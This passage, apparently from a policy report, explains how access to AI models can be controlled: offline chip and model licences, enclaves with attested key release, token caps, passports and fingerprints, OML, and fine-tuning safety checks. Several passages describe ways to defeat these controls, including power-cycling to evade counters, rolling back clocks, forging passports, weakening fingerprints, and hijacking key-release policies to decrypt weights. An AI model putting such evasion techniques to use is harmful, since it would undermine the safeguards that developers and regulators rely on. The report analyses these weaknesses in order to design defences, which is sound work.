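The usual defence is a monotonic counter, which can only go up and keeps its value when the power is off. Flash memory can store the count without power, but it is too slow to update for every operation and wears out with frequent writes. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count at intervals, perhaps hourly, with a capacitor to power one last save if the electricity fails. Without the capacitor, a contractor could evade hourly saves by cutting the power every 59 minutes, and no usage would ever be recorded. A cheaper option is to round the count up at every start, so that cutting the power uses up part of the allowance.

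An attacker might also interfere with the wires that carry signals to the meter. To detect this, the chip can take several readings and compare them. This deters tampering only if the owner loses something when the readings disagree, such as the rest of the current licence. But an ordinary fault could also make the readings disagree, and the contractor would then lose a week's tokens without having done anything wrong.

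Expiry dates require a trustworthy clock. If the contractor can set the clock back to day 15 every morning, the licence never expires. O'Gara and colleagues discuss clocks that only move forward and correct for changes in temperature. An attacker might try to slow such a clock by changing its surroundings or power supply, so it could have sensors that detect such changes and trigger deletion of the machine's keys. It would also need a battery to keep time during shipping and storage.

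Petrie's licences have no expiry date, which avoids attacks on the clock but lets owners stockpile licences. To discourage stockpiling, the regulator could, before issuing more licences, require proof that a chip had used its earlier ones. The proof would be an attestation, a statement about the chip's state that the chip itself signs.

A licence with both an allowance and an expiry date is harder to cheat, because the contractor must defeat both limits to get unlimited use. If the contractor only stops the clock, the 8.75 million tokens last longer but don't increase. If the contractor only resets the meter, the extra use ends after seven days.

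Petrie accepts that the firmware design is vulnerable to physical attacks, but expects them to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This vulnerability matters less for export controls, because a smuggler who breaks the lock on one chip can use only that chip. But an attacker who extracts a model's weights from one machine can copy them to any number of others. Protection that is good enough for licensing chips may therefore be too weak for licensing restricted models.

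### Licences for particular actions

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system called flexHEG. It adds a second processor, called the "guarantee processor", between the AI chip and everything outside it. This processor can inspect the data and instructions passing in and out. Both processors would be inside a tamper-proof enclosure that wipes their secret keys if someone tries to open it.

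Because the second processor can examine the chip's work, an operating licence can cover a particular kind of action. For instance, chips might need a licence only for very large training runs, and an authority might grant it to companies that have passed an audit. The chips could also require an authority to sign its approval of one specific training run.

Petrie and colleagues argue that letting a licence expire is the only reliable way to switch off such a chip remotely. The owner could block a stop command, because it would have to pass through equipment the owner controls, but blocking a renewal would only make the chip stop sooner. The same reasoning applies to updates. A flexHEG chip could, for example, stop working unless its owner installed new firmware every three months, which would also ensure that it eventually received a new public key after a theft.

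Several governments could share control of the licences. If any one government's signature is enough, each can approve its own projects, and none can shut down a chip alone. If all of them have to sign, none can approve a project alone, but each has a veto. Requiring a majority is a compromise. Governments might also want to prove to one another that they have not licensed a certain chip. This is harder than proving that they have, which they can do by showing the licence.

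To limit the issuer's power, a chip whose licence has expired could fall back on a "baseline ruleset", a list of things its owner may always do. The list might include working in small clusters, or running an approved model with its safeguards on. An owner with modest needs might never have to ask for a licence. But it would be hard to make owners install corrections to the baseline, so a loophole could last as long as the chip. An authority might also permanently approve a model and only later discover how people could misuse it.

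FlexHEG is a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to have weaker security and simpler rules.

### From licensing a chip to licensing a model

These licences apply to chips, not models. In the 2024 design, a chip with a valid licence can run the restricted model, another model or a weather simulation. The contractor could also copy an unprotected model to a computer that has no licensing system. FlexHEG could apply rules to particular models, but it would need more than an operating licence for the chip.

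To license one model, the developer would have to identify it in the licence. The developer could do this with a hash of the weights, which would change if anyone altered the file. Before loading a model, the software at the site would hash its weights and compare the result with the hash in the licence. The developer would also have to encrypt the weights so that only the licensed machine could use them, and protect them while the model was running. The software would have to count tokens and record the total where the contractor couldn't reset it.

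The licence should also specify the safeguards, because otherwise the contractor could load the right weights but leave out the classifier that screens the answers. The machine could check the classifier's hash in the same way. Limiting use to code review would be as hard as it is on a central server.

A licence for one fine-tuning run would need more fields:

- the hash of the starting model
- the hash of the training data, or rules that the data must meet
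- the training settings and a ceiling on computation
- a serial number, so that the contractor can't use one approval for two runs
- where the resulting checkpoint may go, and who may use it

Approving the training data by its hash is precise but inflexible. If the contractor corrects one spelling mistake, the hash changes and the training run needs a new licence. The licence could instead set rules for the data, but the machine would then have to check whether the data met them. The new checkpoint also has a different hash from the starting model, so the contractor's existing licence wouldn't cover it. The developer would need to authorise the machine in advance to run whatever checkpoint the training produces, or examine the checkpoint and issue another licence.

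FlexHEG's approval of a specific training run comes closest to a licence that works without contacting the issuer. Petrie and colleagues also discuss limiting training computation, requiring tests during training, and restricting where a trained model can go. A fine-tuning licence could combine these controls if someone built the hardware.

### What companies and governments have done so far

Offline licensing for AI chips still seems to be a proposal. O'Gara and colleagues described research on it as "nascent" in 2025. Their example of a licensing system in commercial use was Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock certain features of Intel's chips. It shows that a chip company can sell permission separately from hardware, but stopping an owner who is determined to break the lock is harder. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap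 and colleagues include offline licensing in their plan for a global "pause button" on AI training. They acknowledge that some of the plan's mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready for use.

In the United States, Congress has concentrated on finding smuggled chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Chip Security Act on 26 March, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the vote was 42 to 0 and that this version did not require companies to add location tracking or a remote off switch.

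The Chip Security Act would require a "chip security mechanism", which could include people counting chips. The bill's March definition, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that owners could prepare for audits if they knew when to expect them. A June text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would give the government a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably verify whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination. A company could meet that requirement without making its chips check a licence.

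Even location tracking has been controversial. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said staff from Nvidia, an association member, had told him they could do the tracking. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

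A bill in the US Congress would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Eastland reports that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress still had to pass.

On 30 November, Nvidia said that "neocloud" companies outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and lets Nvidia verify their identities and locations, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia has not disclosed the penalties for customers who don't comply.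 Knowing where a chip is could help a regulator decide whether to renew the chip's licence, but Fleet Intelligence as described doesn't issue licences or disable unlicensed chips.

### Withdrawing a licence early

Suppose the firm dismisses a contractor two days into a seven-day licence. The machine at the isolated site never receives the cancellation. If the contractor has been using 1.25 million tokens a day, 6.25 million are left for the other five days. If the contractor hasn't used any, all 8.75 million are left.

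For a contractor who uses *r* tokens a day, the amount left after *t* days of a licence that lasts *T* days is

remaining = r × (T − t)

If a central server takes 15 minutes to apply a change, the delay is the same as with a licence that has 15 minutes left. Over a day, which has 96 such periods, the contractor could use about 13,000 more tokens at the same rate.

| Arrangement | Left at an even rate | Most that could be left |
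|---|---|---|
| Seven-day licence, withdrawn after day two | 6.25 million | 8.75 million |
| One-day licence, withdrawn at midday | 625,000 | 1.25 million |
| Central server with a 15-minute delay | About 13,000 | 1.25 million |

The central server's worst case assumes that the contractor has used nothing that day and can use the whole daily allowance in 15 minutes. A rate limit, such as the token bucket described earlier, would reduce this worst case. For the seven-day licence, the machine could enforce a daily limit and cancel unused tokens each night. At most 6.25 million tokens could then remain after day two, but the machine would need a reliable clock to detect the end of each day.

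Petrie's design sets an allowance but no expiry date, so the dismissed contractor could keep the 8.75 million tokens and use them a year later.

One-day licences greatly reduce what a dismissed contractor can use, but they require frequent deliveries. Over 90 days, the eight contractors would need 720 one-day licences, compared with 104 seven-day licences. Bringing a month's worth to the site in one visit would defeat the purpose, because the issuer can only withhold licences it hasn't yet delivered. A contractor dismissed on day two would still have 28 valid licences.

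The firm can also send someone to switch off the machine or take it away. For one contractor in a client's locked room, this may be quicker than waiting for the licence to expire. It is much less practical for thousands of chips in another country, especially if the owner won't let anyone in.

### Central and offline checks compared

| | Central server | Offline licence |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Takes effect within minutes | Takes effect when the licence or allowance runs out |
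| Privacy | Server receives the prompts | Prompts can stay at the site |
| Outages | Nobody can work if the server is unreachable | Work continues until a renewal is due |
| Copying | Server can spot reuse, and the weights stay with the developer | Device numbers and counters prevent reuse, but the site has a copy of the weights |
| Power | Developer can change the terms at any time | Holder keeps the agreed terms until the licence ends |

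Privacy is a strong reason to use an offline licence. A client can have a model review secret source code without sending any of it to the developer. The issuer needs to know only which machine to license and how much use to allow, though it may also ask about the owner, the purpose and the location. However, because the requests stay at the site, only software there can check for suspicious patterns across many of them.

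Controls inside chips also raise privacy concerns, because people may suspect that the chip is reporting on them. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s. It had a built-in way for government agencies to access voice messages, and concerns about privacy and weak security helped prevent its wide adoption. To avoid a similar reaction, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could block prohibited uses themselves instead of reporting them, and that manufacturers could publish how the mechanism works.

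An offline licence protects its holder from short outages but adds new ways to fail. A late renewal stops the machine, and a faulty tamper sensor might too. False alarms may be very rare on any one chip but still regularly interrupt a cluster of thousands.

An offline licence also gives its holder some protection against sudden suspension by the issuer. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, customers who depended on its servers lost the model at once. A firm with its own copy and five days left on an offline licence could have kept using the model until the licence expired. That delay would be a serious problem if the developer had suspended the model because it was dangerous.

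The issuer regains power when a licence is due for renewal, and it has more power with a chip licence than with a model licence. A firm that is refused renewal of a model licence loses one model and can look for another, but refusing to renew a chip licence may stop everything the owner does with that hardware. Petrie thinks regulators should decide chip licence renewals because manufacturers have conflicts of interest, such as a fear of bad publicity if they turn customers down. Manufacturers could still distribute the approved licences from their existing servers.

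In the original example, only one contractor works at an isolated site, so the firm can use both methods. If that contractor doesn't use all of the 2 million tokens set aside for it each day, the firm can't give the rest to the other contractors, because the central server can't read the isolated machine's meter and the day is over by the time someone brings back a reading.

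## Enforcing limits when the model runs on someone else's hardware

An offline licence limits only the machine that checks it. If the contractor at the isolated site can copy the model's weights to another computer, the allowance of 8.75 million tokens a week won't cap the contractor's use, and refusing to renew the licence won't stop anyone who has a copy from using it.

Encrypting a model's weights protects them only while nobody is using the model. A computer normally has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, and whoever administers the computer can usually read its memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) says that homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers, is not yet practical for AI models at scale. A developer therefore has to let the machine read the weights without letting its owner read them.

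One approach uses hardware that shuts the owner out of part of the machine. Another changes the model, either so that it works well only with permission or so that the developer can tell whose copy has leaked. Tracing a leak can help the developer punish unauthorised use, but doesn't prevent it.

### Weights that the machine's owner can't read

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer. The hardware stops all other software, including the operating system, from reading the enclave's memory, and it disables debugging tools an administrator could use to watch the enclave's software run. The hardware can also sign an attestation of what software the enclave is running.

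AI chips make this harder because they are separate from the main processor, and the weights have to move between the two. Some AI chips, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own enclaves and can receive the weights encrypted. A developer can also connect an ordinary AI chip to an enclave on the main processor, but the weights then cross the connection unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement isn't fully secure.

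A reference architecture from NVIDIA, last updated in June 2026, describes how a developer could run a closed model inside an enclave in a customer's own data centre. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the design compares this with the usual choices. An API protects the developer's weights but not the customer's data, while open weights protect the data but give the model away. The enclave hides the prompts and answers from the developer and the weights from the customer.

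### Releasing the key

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* and the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe similar procedures. For the isolated contractor, the procedure might go like this:

1. The developer builds and signs the software that will run in the enclave, and records its hash. It also encrypts the weights.
2. The developer loads the decryption key into a key service, along with a policy that states which software and hardware may receive it.
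3. Someone copies the encrypted weights to the contractor's machine. A thief who intercepts them can't use them without the key.
4. When the machine starts, it hashes the software at each stage. A verifier sends it a fresh random number, and the main processor and the AI chip return signed evidence tied to that number, so an old attestation won't work.
5. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys and includes the public one in its attestation.
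6. The key service checks the attestation against the policy. If everything matches, it encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it to the enclave.
7. The enclave recovers the decryption key, decrypts the weights and begins to answer requests.

If the contractor edits the software to remove the token counter, the hash changes, the key service does not release the key, and the weights stay encrypted. An offline licence can therefore rely on a software counter, as long as the approved software has no flaw that leaks the weights.

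The client has a similar worry about the program, since the developer could have hidden a function in it that copies the client's source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest giving all parties the program's source code and using a reproducible build, a process that always turns the same source code into exactly the same program. Each party can then build the program independently and compare the result with the version in use.

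### What needs a network

Most of this work can happen before the machine reaches the isolated site, and the rest may need only a local connection.

| Task | When | Connection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Build the software and encrypt the weights | In advance | None at the site |
| Register the software's hash and load the key | In advance | None, if someone brings the key service to the site |
| Get the AI chip's reference measurements | In advance | None later, if the site stores a copy |
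| Attest and release the key | At every start | Local network to the key service |
| Answer requests and count tokens | During use | None |
| Renew the licence or update the software | At intervals | None, if someone brings the files |

NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires the software's hash to be registered before any production key is released. During attestation, the verifier needs reference measurements, which are the values that a genuine, unmodified chip should report. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* therefore advises isolated sites to store these measurements beforehand.

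If the key service is at the site, the developer has to keep control of its policy. A contractor who could edit the policy could approve software with no token counter. NVIDIA therefore gives the developer control over releasing the key and the customer control over the infrastructure.

The same danger exists in the cloud. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over a developer's administrator account at Amazon, finds the encrypted weights and changes the policy to gain permission to decrypt them. Running the key service inside an enclave prevents this. But some enclaves have no permanent storage, so a power cut could erase the key.

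For especially risky models, one proposal is to keep the key service offline until the enclave needs it. This gives an attacker fewer chances to request the key. At an isolated site, however, the model could stay unavailable after a crash until somebody arrives to connect the service.

Withholding the key also doesn't stop a model that is already running, because the enclave has the decrypted weights in memory. If the firm dismisses the contractor on day two, the machine can keep running the model until it restarts or the approved software shuts itself down. The software therefore needs to enforce the licence's allowance and expiry date.

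### Counting tokens and stopping at the cap

The developer has to write the token counter into the approved software. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires any component that can read the weights, prompts or answers to be inside the attested part of the machine, and the counter processes prompts and answers. When the allowance runs out, the software can refuse further requests and erase its key and the decrypted weights.

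The enclave could enforce other conditions in the same way. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) suggests that the enclave might require a safety classifier's signature before running a request, or limit how fast data can leave. A token cap can also slow the theft of weights if the model's answers are the only data that can leave. At 1.25 million tokens a day and about 4 bytes per token, 5 megabytes would leave the enclave daily, so stealing a 500-gigabyte model would take about 274 years.

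The enclave also needs a protected counter like those described in the previous section, or the contractor could restore an old backup and reuse the same tokens.

*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) addresses this problem for information that reveals more about a model than its ordinary answers do, such as token probabilities. A rival can use this information to imitate the model more efficiently. Das's central point is that attestation shows what software is running, but not whether that software may release a particular piece of information now.

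Suppose a developer lets an outside tester export 100 sets of token probabilities. Under Das's proposal, the enclave computes each set but holds it back as a "candidate release". Protected software checks who asked for it, where it is going and how much the tester has already received. It then deducts one set from the allowance and authorises that specific release. A final gate checks the authorisation before letting the data out. The 101st request fails even if the tester restores an old copy of the machine, because the count is stored where restoring the machine can't change it.

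Das's scheme doesn't restrict ordinary answers, so a customer could still use them to train an imitation. It also has to cover every route out of the machine, including diagnostic tools and connections between chips. The document, dated 6 September 2026, is an individual draft by an independent inventor, not an agreed IETF standard. Das lists major limitations of the sample code: it keeps its count in an ordinary database without hardware protection against rollback, and it can't close off other routes out.

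### Products and deployments

Some closed models run on other organisations' computers. OpenAI's o3, for example, runs at Los Alamos. But Los Alamos is a government nuclear laboratory with a classified network, so this deployment doesn't show that a developer could safely give the weights to an ordinary customer.

Commercial products for protected execution are available. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* announce that a related design, which runs AI software in protected containers on H100 and H200 chips, is generally available. Cohere's *Security Model* describes the AI developer's Model Vault Encrypted service, which protects the contents of requests inside confidential virtual machines (enclaves that each contain a complete virtual computer).

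NVIDIA's design for closed models is a blueprint, and NVIDIA's documents don't name a developer that has installed a model this way. NVIDIA has validated the design with Fortanix on Dell servers containing eight RTX PRO 6000 chips. Fortanix supplies the attestation and key services, which the validated machines connect to over the network. An isolated site would need local versions of these services, and Fortanix offers on-premises products.

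Each of these servers has about 760 gibibytes of memory on its AI chips. At one byte per weight, about 800 billion weights would fill that memory, leaving no room for the calculations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models at up to a few trillion weights, so some models would need several servers with protected connections between them.

Anthropic's work concerns its own servers. Most of the software that runs its models changes often, so the company is exploring a design that leaves that software outside the protected area. A small program called a loader runs inside the area, where it decrypts the data and sends it to the AI chip. The loader accepts only programs signed by a secure build server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code. Anthropic describes this as early research and hasn't said what products might result.

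For now, Anthropic relies on its computing providers for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines. This may be reasonable in a large cloud data centre, but it is poorly suited to the isolated site, where the people with physical access to the hardware are the ones the developer wants to keep away from the weights.

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims performance "comparable to unencrypted models". This is a seller's general description, so a buyer would need measurements for the particular model, chips and prompt lengths. Idle hardware may cost more than slower answers. NVIDIA's configuration template rules out its usual ways of sharing a chip between virtual machines, and a contractor who uses 1.25 million tokens a day averages only about 14 a second, which could leave much of a chip's capacity unused.

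### Trusting the chip maker and the building

An attestation is only as reliable as the hardware that signs it. If someone steals the signing keys, or the chip measures its software incorrectly, the key service could release the weights to an unsafe machine. Outsiders have limited ways to check for either problem. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a security analysis of NVIDIA's system, reports that most of the system's confidential-computing components are closed, meaning they are either built into the chips or available only as compiled programs without source code.

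Cohere says enclaves do not fully eliminate attacks by people with deep physical access, or leaks through side channels such as timing. An observer may also learn the size and timing of requests and which model received them. The machine's operator can still switch it off, which doesn't endanger the weights but could interrupt the client's work.

For models whose theft would be most dangerous, a RAND report cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommends enclaves that have defences against physical attack and that create and store keys internally. At the isolated site, a developer might add cameras, seals and inspections, or refuse to install the model.

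### Passports inside the model

A developer without suitable hardware can try to build the permission into the model. One method uses a passport, a secret set of data without which the model performs poorly.

Many neural networks contain normalisation layers, which adjust the scale of the numbers passing through them. For a normalised number *x*, such a layer computes

output = γ·x + β

An ordinary network learns the scale γ and shift β during training, but a passport network calculates them from secret images, called a passport. If the correct passport gives γ = 2 and β = 1, an input of 3 becomes 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. A false passport might give γ = −1 and β = 4, which turns the same input into 1. Errors like this in several layers can ruin the final answer.

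This method can prevent unauthorised use, but someone who has both the model and its passport can copy them together. It can also reduce accuracy. *Steganographic Passport* (Cui, Meng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the image classifier ResNet-18 correctly labelled 76.42% of one set of images without protection, but 62.88% with an older passport method. On an easier set, the loss was below one percentage point. Older methods that control use also require retraining the model for each new passport, which would be very expensive for a frontier model.

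Cui and colleagues avoid the retraining by giving up control over the model's use. They train two versions of the model that share most of their weights. Customers receive the version that runs without a passport, and the owner keeps the version that uses one. To add a customer, the owner alters the passport images to hide a picture that identifies the customer, then gives the customer the altered images. The owner can later use a secret key to recover the picture and confirm that the customer has a licence.

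The model also contains the owner's signature. The owner hashes the original passport to get a series of plus and minus signs, then trains the model so that the signs of certain internal values match that series. The hash of an unrelated passport would match about half of the signs by chance.

Cui and colleagues tested whether the signature survives further training by fine-tuning ResNet-18 on new images in eight experiments. On average, 97.03% of the signs still matched. The lowest result was 93.86%, just above their pass mark of 93%. In another test, they deleted 80% of the weights. The signature remained intact, although the model's accuracy fell to about 50%.

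They also tested a forgery attack in which a thief retrains the model to fit a false passport. The thief matched every sign in three of eight cases. Even then, the customer's version and the passport version differed in accuracy by at least 1.83 percentage points, above the permitted 0.05, so the forgery failed the full test.

The evidence for identifying customers is weaker. A picture recovered with the right key scored 41.47 on a measure of similarity to the original, while pictures recovered with wrong keys chosen from similar images averaged 35.89. Cui and colleagues set the pass mark at 41 after seeing these results, so the narrow margin needs testing on new cases. All the models were small image classifiers, and large language models might behave differently.

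Every customer receives the same weights under this scheme, so if a copy appears online without a passport, the signature identifies the model's owner but not the customer who leaked it.

### A different fingerprint for each copy

The developer can trace a leak to one customer by giving each copy its own fingerprint, a set of secret prompts to which that copy gives unusual answers. The developer later sends the prompts to a suspicious service and compares the answers with its records.

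A good answer should be rare enough to identify the copy but plausible enough for the model to learn easily. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that looks for such answers just outside the model's likely choices. Suppose the secret prompt is "The lighthouse keeper's favourite metal was", and the unmodified model gives these probabilities for the next word:

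| Word | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| iron | 40% | 40% |
| gold | 25% | 65% |
| brass | 20% | 85% |
| copper | 6% | 91% |
| tin | 3% | 94% |
| zinc | 2% | 96% |

With a threshold of 80%, the likely group ends at "brass", where the running total first reaches 80%. The method then picks one of the next few words at random, perhaps "tin". If the answer needs more words, the method adds whichever the model considers most likely after "tin". The developer then fine-tunes one customer's copy to give this answer.

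An unmodified model would answer "tin" 3% of the time. If five secret prompts each had an independent 3% chance of producing the right answer by accident, the chance of all five doing so would be about 1 in 41 million.

*OML* (Cheng, 2025) reports that researchers put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model, without a measurable drop on standard tests. Earlier work had managed about a hundredth as many. Having many fingerprints helps because a service that recognises a fingerprint's secret prompt can block it next time. If the developer used five new prompts for each check, the supply would last for more than 4,900 checks.

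Cheng says that the fingerprints survive further fine-tuning, but gives no survival rate to compare with the passport study's 97.03%. The fingerprints can also fail in other ways. Several customers might combine their copies to weaken the fingerprints, or train a new model on a fingerprinted model's answers. A service might also notice that a secret prompt produces unusual patterns in the model's output.

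The developer also needs to be able to send prompts to the suspected copy. Nobody outside can do this if the isolated contractor runs an unauthorised copy in the same locked room. Fingerprints are more useful when someone offers the leaked model as a public service, but even then the developer can only use them to identify the source of the leak, not to switch the copy off.

### Open to download, with permission for each request

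*Reclaiming "Open AI"* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes a format called OML, for "open-access, monetizable, and loyal". Anyone could download an OML model and run it on their own computer, but it would give useful answers only with the owner's permission. The owner could charge for each request or refuse any that broke its rules.

For a prompt *x*, the user's software computes a short value *h*(*x*), such as a hash, and sends it to the owner. The owner uses a secret key *k* to calculate a permission

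p = σ(h(x), k)

and returns it. The user then gives the model both *x* and *p*. With the right permission, the answer should be close to the original model's. A permission for one prompt shouldn't work for another, and nobody should be able to calculate a new one without *k*.

If the owner receives only a hash, the prompt stays private, but the owner can't tell whether it is harmful. The owner could ask for more informative features of the prompt, but this would reduce privacy. The system also requires contact with the owner for each new prompt. An isolated contractor could request permissions in advance only for prompts it had already written, so OML in this form offers less independence than an offline licence.

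A simple permission check in front of the model doesn't work, because users have the software and can delete the check. Cheng and colleagues therefore want the check to be so entangled with the model that removing it would cost more than the model is worth. For example, many networks contain the function max(*x*, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero. They suggest changing it to max(*x*, 1) when permission is missing, which would spoil the calculation. A skilled attacker might still find the change and reverse it.

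Enclaves offer stronger protection. Cheng considers them impractical for large models because AI chips with enclaves aren't commercially available, but NVIDIA now sells such chips.

Homomorphic encryption would let a user run a fully encrypted model and get an encrypted answer that only the model's owner could decrypt. Cheng estimates that this takes about 1,000 times as much computation, so an answer that normally takes five seconds would take about 83 minutes. The weights would also have to be whole numbers, which could reduce the quality of the answers.

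No version of OML can perfectly protect a model against someone with unlimited permitted requests, who could eventually reconstruct what the model does from its answers. Cheng therefore concludes that owners need to limit how many permissions they issue.

The practical version, OML 1.0, drops the requirement for permission before use. A company that wants to host the model agrees to the terms, pays a deposit and receives a copy with its own fingerprints. The company is supposed to report every use. Independent checkers send secret prompts to the company's service. If the service gives a fingerprinted answer and there is no record of permission for that use, the company can lose its deposit.

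Cheng and colleagues use the term "next-day security" for catching cheating after it happens and penalizing it by taking a deposit. If cheating would earn a company $10,000 and the chance of getting caught is 20%, the deposit has to exceed $50,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. This could work for unpaid bills, but it is much less suitable for a model that could help someone carry out a serious attack, because the checkers would discover the misuse only after the model had answered. Cheng and colleagues accept that some harms are too serious to put a price on, and that an owner can't take back a host's access to an OML 1.0 model.

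## Permission to fine-tune and to share the result

When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through an API, the checkpoint stays on the developer's servers, so the developer doesn't need enclaves or fingerprints to keep control of it. But the customer may want contractors or clients to use the tuned model too.

Suppose the security firm in the running example wants a model that describes software flaws in the firm's house style. It has 500 past reports to train on. Three of its eight contractors will use the model, and client A has asked for it too. The firm might need as many as five permissions, and it needn't give them all to the same people:

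| Permission | What the holder can do | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Submit training data | Choose the examples the model learns from | A contractor who knows the reports |
| Start a job | Spend money and create a new model | A technical manager |
| Run the checkpoint | Send it requests | Three contractors |
| Share the checkpoint | Let other people run it | The owner of the firm's account |
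| Take the weights away | Run, copy or change the model anywhere | Usually nobody, if the model is closed |

### From training file to checkpoint

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a fine-tuning job from start to finish. The firm puts its examples in a text file, one per line, each pairing a request with the answer the model should give. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. The firm uploads the file and receives an identifier for it.

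To start the job, the firm sends this identifier with the name of a base model and a training method. The base can be a model the firm has already fine-tuned. OpenAI's servers then adjust the weights to make the model's answers more like the examples. A sample job in OpenAI's guide makes ten passes through the whole file, called epochs, trains on 1,700 tokens in total and finishes in about 15 minutes.

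OpenAI saves a checkpoint after every epoch and keeps the last three. An earlier checkpoint may work better than the final one, because a model trained for too long can memorise its examples instead of learning from them. Because of memorisation, the firm should also assume that anyone who can run the model may be able to learn something about its training data. If the 500 reports describe client B's unfixed flaws, for example, a contractor who can only send requests to the checkpoint might still get it to reveal some of those flaws.

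To use the finished model, the firm puts the model's name, which begins with "ft:", in an ordinary API request. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, which also offers OpenAI's models, someone with a suitable role must deploy the tuned model first. A firm can therefore let a contractor train models without letting that contractor put them into service. Once a model is deployed, Microsoft usually charges an hourly hosting fee, even if nobody uses the model. Microsoft stores undeployed models for free. It deletes a deployment that nobody has used for 15 days but keeps the model, so the customer can deploy it again.

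Large companies can separate these permissions further. In a design that Microsoft recommends, all training happens in one central account. Data scientists send it training data and start jobs through automated scripts, but they can't log in to it. The finished models run in separate accounts.

Training data can also come from another model. OpenAI's guide suggests collecting a large model's best answers and training a smaller model on them, a technique called distillation. A firm with permission to use the large model and to tune the small one could transfer some of the large model's skill at a particular task. People without access to the large model could then use that skill through the small one. A developer that restricts a model therefore needs to decide whether customers may train other models on its answers.

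### Checks on the data and the tuned model

Because even a small fine-tune can weaken a model's safeguards, providers check what goes into a job, what comes out, or both.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Before training, software scans the examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds anything above a set severity, the job fails and the customer learns which categories caused the failure. After training, an automated system holds simulated conversations with the tuned model. If too many of the model's answers are harmful, the customer can't deploy it. Customers pay nothing for a job that fails either check, and they can't change the thresholds.

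Microsoft keeps only the final verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable". This protects the customer's data, but it leaves little for an investigator to examine if the model later causes harm.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories in which OpenAI tests a tuned model, including threats, hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on committing illicit acts. Each category has a pass mark for the model's answers, and OpenAI blocks a model that falls below any of them. The customer can see which categories the model failed and add training examples to correct the failures. OpenAI still advises customers to run tests for their own use.

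The firm would need to follow that advice. None of the 13 categories is specifically about hacking, although the one for illicit acts may cover some of it. A model that wrote attack code too readily might pass if the test prompts didn't ask for any. Scanning the training data is an even weaker safeguard, because harmless-looking examples can change how a model responds to quite different requests. Testing the tuned model can reveal such a change, but only if the test includes the kind of request affected.

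### Sharing within one organisation

OpenAI's *Checkpoints*, a reference for programmers, describes how a customer can share a checkpoint of a tuned model. An owner of the organisation sends OpenAI the checkpoint's name and a list of the projects that may use it. This requires an admin API key, so a contractor who can run the checkpoint with an ordinary project key can't use that key to give another project access. The owner can also list the existing permissions and delete any of them. Microsoft's *Create a checkpoint permission* documents the same command, which also requires an admin key there.

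Each permission record contains an identifier, a creation time and the project it covers. It has no field for an expiry date, a purpose or a token limit. To end a contractor's access to the model on day 30, the firm has to delete the permission that day or write a program to do it. Any limit on use has to come from the project's budget. The permission covers a whole project, so the three contractors again need separate projects if the firm may want to end access for only one contractor.

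Sharing the checkpoint with client A is more difficult, because OpenAI's command shares it only with other projects in the same organisation. Client A has its own OpenAI account, so the firm can't add the client's projects to the list. The firm could create a project for client A within its own organisation, but it would then pay for the client's requests and be responsible for them. Or it could act as an intermediary by building a service that forwards the client's requests to the model.

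### Moving a tuned model to another company

Amazon Bedrock customers can share a tuned model with another account. The owner shares the model through a separate Amazon service for sharing resources, according to AWS's *Share a model for another account to use*. The recipient accepts the share and, according to AWS's *Share a model with another account*, must copy the model into an Amazon region before using it.

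However, AWS's *Fulfill prerequisites to share models* requires both accounts to belong to the same organisation in AWS Organizations, Amazon's system for managing groups of accounts. This requirement suits a company with several departments. Client A could accept an invitation to join the firm's organisation, but few clients would want a supplier to manage their cloud account for the sake of one model.

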